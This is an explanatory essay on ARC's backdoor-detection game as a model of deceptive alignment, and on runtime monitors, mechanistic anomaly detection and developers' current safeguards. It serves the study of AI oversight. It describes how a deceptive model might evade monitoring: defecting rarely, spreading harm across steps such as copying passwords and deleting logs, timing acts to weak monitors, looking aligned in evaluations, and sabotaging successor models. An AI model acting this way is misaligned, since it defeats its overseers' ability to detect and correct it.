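The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, contrasts a deceptively aligned model with a "robustly aligned" one, which keeps performing well outside training. A "defection trigger" is an input with clues that training is over, on which the deceptive model behaves badly. Each part of the backdoor game has a counterpart:

| In the backdoor game | In deceptive alignment | How well they match |
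|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, drawn from D | Training inputs | Roughly. Users also send harmless inputs unlike anything in training. |
| Clean model f | A fully cooperative model | Nobody picks this model to make the defender's job hard. ARC lets the attacker choose it as a worst case. |
| Backdoored model f\* | The deceptively aligned model | Well. Both behave almost exactly like the clean model on ordinary inputs. |
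| Trigger x\* | A defection trigger | Poorly. The game draws x\* at random, but a deceptive model's own reasoning determines when it defects. |
| Attacker | The training process | Poorly. Training has no secret key and no plan. |

The game allows only answers of 0 or 1, while the models ARC worries about write text and take actions. ARC suggests reading a longer output one bit at a time and ignoring bits that don't matter, such as differences in phrasing, but someone still has to decide which bits matter.

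The analogy also gives a reason to expect a small ε, which here is the share of training inputs on which the deceptive model departs from the cooperative one. Suppose a developer trains a network with a billion parameters on a billion examples. If the model defected on one input in a million, it would do so about a thousand times during training, and training would correct the behavior. ARC therefore finds it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension, the condition for a defender with unlimited computing power to win the game. However, a model that defected on one input in 10 billion would probably never do so during this training run, and because of the constants in the proof, relearn-and-vote is not guaranteed to do better than guessing at that rate.

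### Where the analogy breaks

The defender has a chance in the game because the trigger is random, but a deceptive model would not defect at random points. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an unsigned web page, adds that such a model's triggers would have to be good opportunities to do the harm it intends.

The difference between a planted backdoor and deception that arises in ordinary training matters most for relearn-and-vote, which compares the suspect model's answer with those of freshly trained models. In the backdoor game, a fresh model has no reason to reproduce a change that the attacker made at one random input. But if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, similar training could do so again. The fresh models might all notice the same clue and defect along with the original, and the vote would then treat the input as normal. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge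 that their defense may work only because of this difference.

ARC worries that many other ways of replacing a strange model with a more normal one might also favor deception, because planning toward a goal is a more general strategy than the alternatives. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in picking a random model close to the suspect one, which doesn't involve training from scratch.

The impossibility proofs also apply less directly when there is no attacker, since training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits that no efficient defender can flag. ARC still takes the proof about these circuits as a warning, because people already struggle to understand how trained networks work, and a network could hide its reasons for defecting without such precise obfuscation.

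Unlike Eve's client, a developer can also see the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training data and the record of training might help in the way the original key K would help against the obfuscated circuits, but nobody has shown how to extract a comparable key from them.

ARC proposes several variants of the game that might fit better. One requires an algorithm to learn the clean function from a dataset. Another lets the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, much as a deceptive model might wait for evidence that its developer could not easily fake. Others limit the attacker's computation, or require the attacker to show the defender every step of it, which represents observing the training process.

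### When a flag at runtime is enough

Christiano and colleagues argue that runtime detection is enough if the attacker can modify the model only once, because detection gives the defender something like an extra chance to modify the model afterwards. For deceptive alignment, they add that a developer can run a monitoring system alongside the model.

The argument works well in some settings. Suppose the tax agency's model screens filings overnight and staff send out the decisions in the morning. If a monitor flags a filing at midnight, the staff have hours to give it to an auditor, who can work out the right answer. They can do this without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. But the agency needs enough auditors to handle the false alarms, which will far outnumber the real ones if triggers are rare.

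The condition that the attacker modifies the model only once is harder to meet. Training plays the attacker's role here, and developers keep updating their models, so each round of training is another modification. A monitor that worked on one version may not work on the next. If the developer trains the model on the inputs that the monitor flagged, the model may learn to avoid flags while keeping the motive behind its behavior.

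Flags on single inputs also fail when the bad behavior is spread over many steps. Suppose the agency lets an AI agent maintain its software. At step 40 the agent copies a file of passwords to a backup folder, at step 900 it gives an outside contractor access to that folder, and at step 2,000 it deletes the log. Each step has an innocent explanation, so a monitor that judges them one at a time may flag none of them. The monitor would also need a very low false positive rate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless step in a thousand and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 63% of harmless thousand-step runs. Judging the whole run as one input solves both problems, but the verdict may come after the contractor has taken the passwords.

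Timing matters most for acts that can't be undone. A monitor that catches 99% of triggers would reduce a hundred fraudulent filings to about one, but if the trigger sets off a single irreversible act, there is still a 1% chance that the act goes through. The overseer can hold back each dangerous action until the monitor has checked it, though this slows the system. Even then, an average catch rate may overstate the protection, because a deceptive model would choose when to act and might pick a moment when the monitor performs badly.

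Someone also has to judge whether a flag is right. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director writes that even people optimistic about monitoring expect it to break down eventually, when humans with only untrusted advice can't recognize a malicious act even if someone points it out. If the adviser is another AI system, they may not be able to tell a real warning from a false one. An auditor can judge a tax filing by reading it, but might not be able to evaluate a thousand lines of unfamiliar code that a more capable system wrote without explaining why.

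### Decisions that need a verdict on the model

A developer decides whether to release a model before there are any flags from public use. Publishing the weights makes this worse, because anyone can then run the model without the developer's monitor. Developers also use existing models to help build new ones. A deceptive model could sabotage its successor through many small choices in data and code, which is another case of misbehavior spread over many actions.

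The case for a verdict on the model is also strong when a developer is considering further training, because a runtime flag looks the same whether the model made an isolated mistake or had been waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Correcting the flagged examples is a sensible repair for an isolated mistake, but it could hide the problem if the model had been waiting. *Returning to ARC* describes how this could happen. Developers build training environments that penalize bad behavior, and the model could still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty.

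Unlike Eve's model, a deceptive model has no saboteur to sue, so a court or regulator would more likely ask what the developer knew, what it tested and why it released the model anyway. Records from before the release would help answer this. A flag raised a year after release would show that something went wrong, but not whether the developer could have known.

Yet a verdict is the hardest of the three goals to reach from behavior alone. ARC's executive director writes that AI systems already know when someone is evaluating them, and that a system that wanted wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. A cooperative model and a deceptive one would then be equally likely to score well, as in the 20-bit example, except that here the deceptive model itself would make the results match.

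Examining the weights avoids that problem but runs into another. The proofs about undetectable backdoors concern whether someone tampered with a model, and a developer who worries about deceptive alignment wants to know whether the model would ever do something terrible. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* contains a short proof that this second question is hard too, even for a network with a single hidden layer and no attacker. The proof takes a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and turns it into a network:

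1. For each variable, a group of neurons adds 1 to the output if the corresponding input is exactly +1 or −1, and less than 1 otherwise.
2. For each rule of the puzzle, another neuron subtracts from the output if the inputs break the rule.
3. The output can therefore reach n only if the inputs encode a solution to the puzzle.

A fast method to decide whether any input pushes the output to n would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The result covers the worst case. The page cites a conjecture that the question is easy on average for networks from a given training process. A proof of that conjecture would be much more relevant to developers.

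A developer who could reliably tell that a model was misaligned would still have to decide what to do about it. *Returning to ARC* warns that there may be no good response. More monitoring and better training might not be enough, and halting development would become harder to sustain over time.

### When corrected outputs are enough

The mitigators for structured data are attractive for this problem because they query the model only on random, ordinary-looking inputs and never submit the suspicious one. A deceptively aligned model would be accurate on ordinary inputs, since that is how it got through training. If it handled each query separately, it would have no sign that training was over and would answer honestly. The overseer could then reconstruct the right answer to the question on which the model would have defected.

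Correcting outputs suits tasks where only the answer matters, such as estimating unreported income that follows a roughly linear formula. The overseer gets a usable figure without deciding whether the model is deceptive. But the overseer also gets no warning if it is, so the developer would have no reason to investigate the training method that produced the model, and might use that method again for a system whose outputs nobody can correct.

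Most uses of advanced AI models don't have this kind of structure. The mitigators combine answers by majority vote or by taking the median, which is difficult for open-ended tasks. For example, twenty-one acceptable letters to a taxpayer, all different, have no majority or median. The mitigators would carry over only if natural language were randomly self-reducible, and Alam and Saalmann leave open whether it is. Rephrasing a request is no substitute, because if the request reveals that the model now controls a real payment system, every paraphrase probably will too.

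It is also hard to choose the canonical models that the corrected outputs have to match. For Eve's model, the agency could choose "whatever honest training would produce". This doesn't help against deceptive alignment, because honest training produced the deceptive model. A mitigator could satisfy the definition and still return the answers of another model with the same fault. The overseer needs a standard that doesn't depend on training, such as labels that people can check, but these are hardest to get for tasks that people can't do themselves.

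### Defenses that read the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about mechanistic defenses, such as the leaf-depth check for decision trees. If a detector could identify the internal process a deceptive model uses to determine whether it is in training, they expect the detector to transfer well from backdoors to deceptive alignment, because it would not rely on relearning. They also said they had few examples of such defenses.

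ARC's name for the general idea is mechanistic anomaly detection, and the usual illustration is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described the first steps, and the method would go roughly as follows:

1. Collect many trusted cases in which the system's actions led the cameras to show the diamond in place.
2. Find an explanation of why the cameras showed it. In the trusted cases, the explanation includes the diamond really being there.
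3. For each new case, check whether the same explanation still accounts for what the cameras show.
4. Raise a flag if it doesn't, for example because the system stole the diamond and tampered with the cameras.

Nobody could carry out the second step. ARC acknowledged at the time that it had no adequate notion of what an explanation is.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried simpler versions of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained detectors to flag inputs on which a model's internal features differed substantially from those in the training environment, and tested many features and scoring rules on language models designed to behave oddly. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They suggest that such methods may be good enough when little is at stake, but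 ARC wanted them for cases where more is at stake.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC researcher, explains why a better detector may not be enough. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which never happened in the trusted cases, and the system defeats it with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a reason the detector has never seen, so it may raise a false alarm. The researcher expects false alarms even when a robber uses a different kind of drill, though others at ARC thought that only stranger events would cause them.

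ARC proposed distinguishing tampering from harmless novelty by relying on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If one deletes half of an honest guard's actions, the diamond may be gone, but then every camera shows an empty case. After the same deletion in a tampering system, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty case. A detector could try many such deletions and flag the system if the cameras ever show conflicting scenes.

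The former researcher likes the idea but lists several problems. There are exponentially many subsets of actions to try, although a clever search might get around this. A system that hires people to tamper with the cameras could escape detection, because hiring half as many people might still produce a coherent picture. If a robber is also attacking the cameras, an honest guard who protects only half of them leaves the others showing something different, so the detector would flag the guard.

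For deceptive alignment, the most serious objection concerns what counts as the usual reason for an action. A deceptive model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and when it betrays its developer, it acts for the same reason. A detector that defines "the usual reason" narrowly would raise constant false alarms, but one that defines it broadly enough to avoid them may miss the betrayal. The former researcher does not rule out a definition that avoids both problems but sees no reason to believe one exists.

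Even a simpler version of the problem, which ARC calls safe distillation, looks difficult. A slow, trusted model defines the right answers, and the detector must flag cases where a faster, untrusted model would disagree with it, without running the slow one. The trusted model makes clear what counts as an anomaly, just as the fixed clean model does in the backdoor game. The former researcher's counterexample is a fast chess program and an exhaustive search through every possible game. They often choose the same move, but the program's internal calculations don't correspond to steps of the search, so it is hard to see how comparing them would reveal a deliberately bad move.

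Mechanistic anomaly detection is no longer central to ARC's plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by a researcher at ARC, describes it as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". According to the post, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for one, but many of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

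Under ARC's current plan, researchers would monitor training, record each new piece of structure as it appears in the network, and use these records to help an algorithm estimate how often the finished model would cause a catastrophe. The developer would then train the model to lower this estimate. In backdoor defense terms, the estimate is a model-level measure and the training is an attempt at global mitigation. ARC, which argued for runtime detection as a way around undetectable backdoors, now works mainly on the model as a whole. Its plan relies on access to the training process, which the undetectability proofs don't give the defender. The post's author believes that monitoring training is necessary because obfuscated weights could otherwise make any efficient analysis fail.

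It is hard to estimate the probability of rare events by testing. If a model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing. ARC wants to calculate such probabilities from the weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that the "explanation" the algorithm uses might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Such an explanation would be fine for reducing the estimated risk during training, but it would be poor evidence for a regulator who wants to know why the developer considered the model safe.

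*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a first result for simple networks with random weights. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and estimates the statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, at a fixed depth the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much computation as sampling, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to measure, with an error under 30%.

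These networks had learned nothing, so they could not be deceptive. The method assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks small deviations from it, but training can make more complicated deviations important. ARC plans to supply "advice" about which deviations to track and to update it with every training step, which it expects to be much harder than the work so far. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers did not optimize it for the hardware.

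ARC expects that its approach, if it worked for the largest models, could catch deceptive alignment during training, even in a model that behaved well on every training input. ARC's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The riskier of the plan's two assumptions is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, and the director thinks this is less than 50% likely to be true.

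### What developers do now

In the meantime, developers test a model before release and monitor its actions afterwards. The cases below involve no planted backdoors, known triggers, or clean models for comparison, so nobody can score the developers' methods the way an experimenter scores a defense.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, contains something close to a verdict on a model. Anthropic evaluated Opus 5 before release and compared it with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

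A comparison like this is useful because developers have no model that they know to be clean. It shows whether evaluation results are worse than last time, but not whether the model is deceptive. If both models had a fault that the evaluations could not detect, the comparison would miss it too. Limited capability is a separate reason for reassurance, because a model that cannot carry out a dangerous plan poses less risk even if an evaluation has misjudged its motives.

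OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), from July 20, describes a case in which evaluations before deployment were not enough. OpenAI had given some of its own staff access to a model that it had trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it made several changes that correspond to different goals:

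- It used the failures to build new evaluations, which improve the verdict on the model.
- It improved the model's behavior on long tasks, which is a kind of global mitigation.
- It added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the model's complete course of action on a task. This is input-level detection with the entire run as the input.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it, so that they could respond to problems.

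OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behavior, so a developer also needs close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back a model. Christiano and colleagues likewise hold that overseers should be able to act at runtime. Even so, OpenAI first responded to the failures by pausing access to the whole model, and it had to decide when the model was safe enough to use again.

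The episode is better evidence about careless or overly persistent models than about deceptive ones. OpenAI attributes the risk to persistence, which gives a long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI could learn from the failures because they appeared during limited internal use, when it could still pause access and repair the model. A deceptively aligned model waiting for a wider release would have had good reason to behave well during that period, and the new evaluations would then not have reflected its real intentions.
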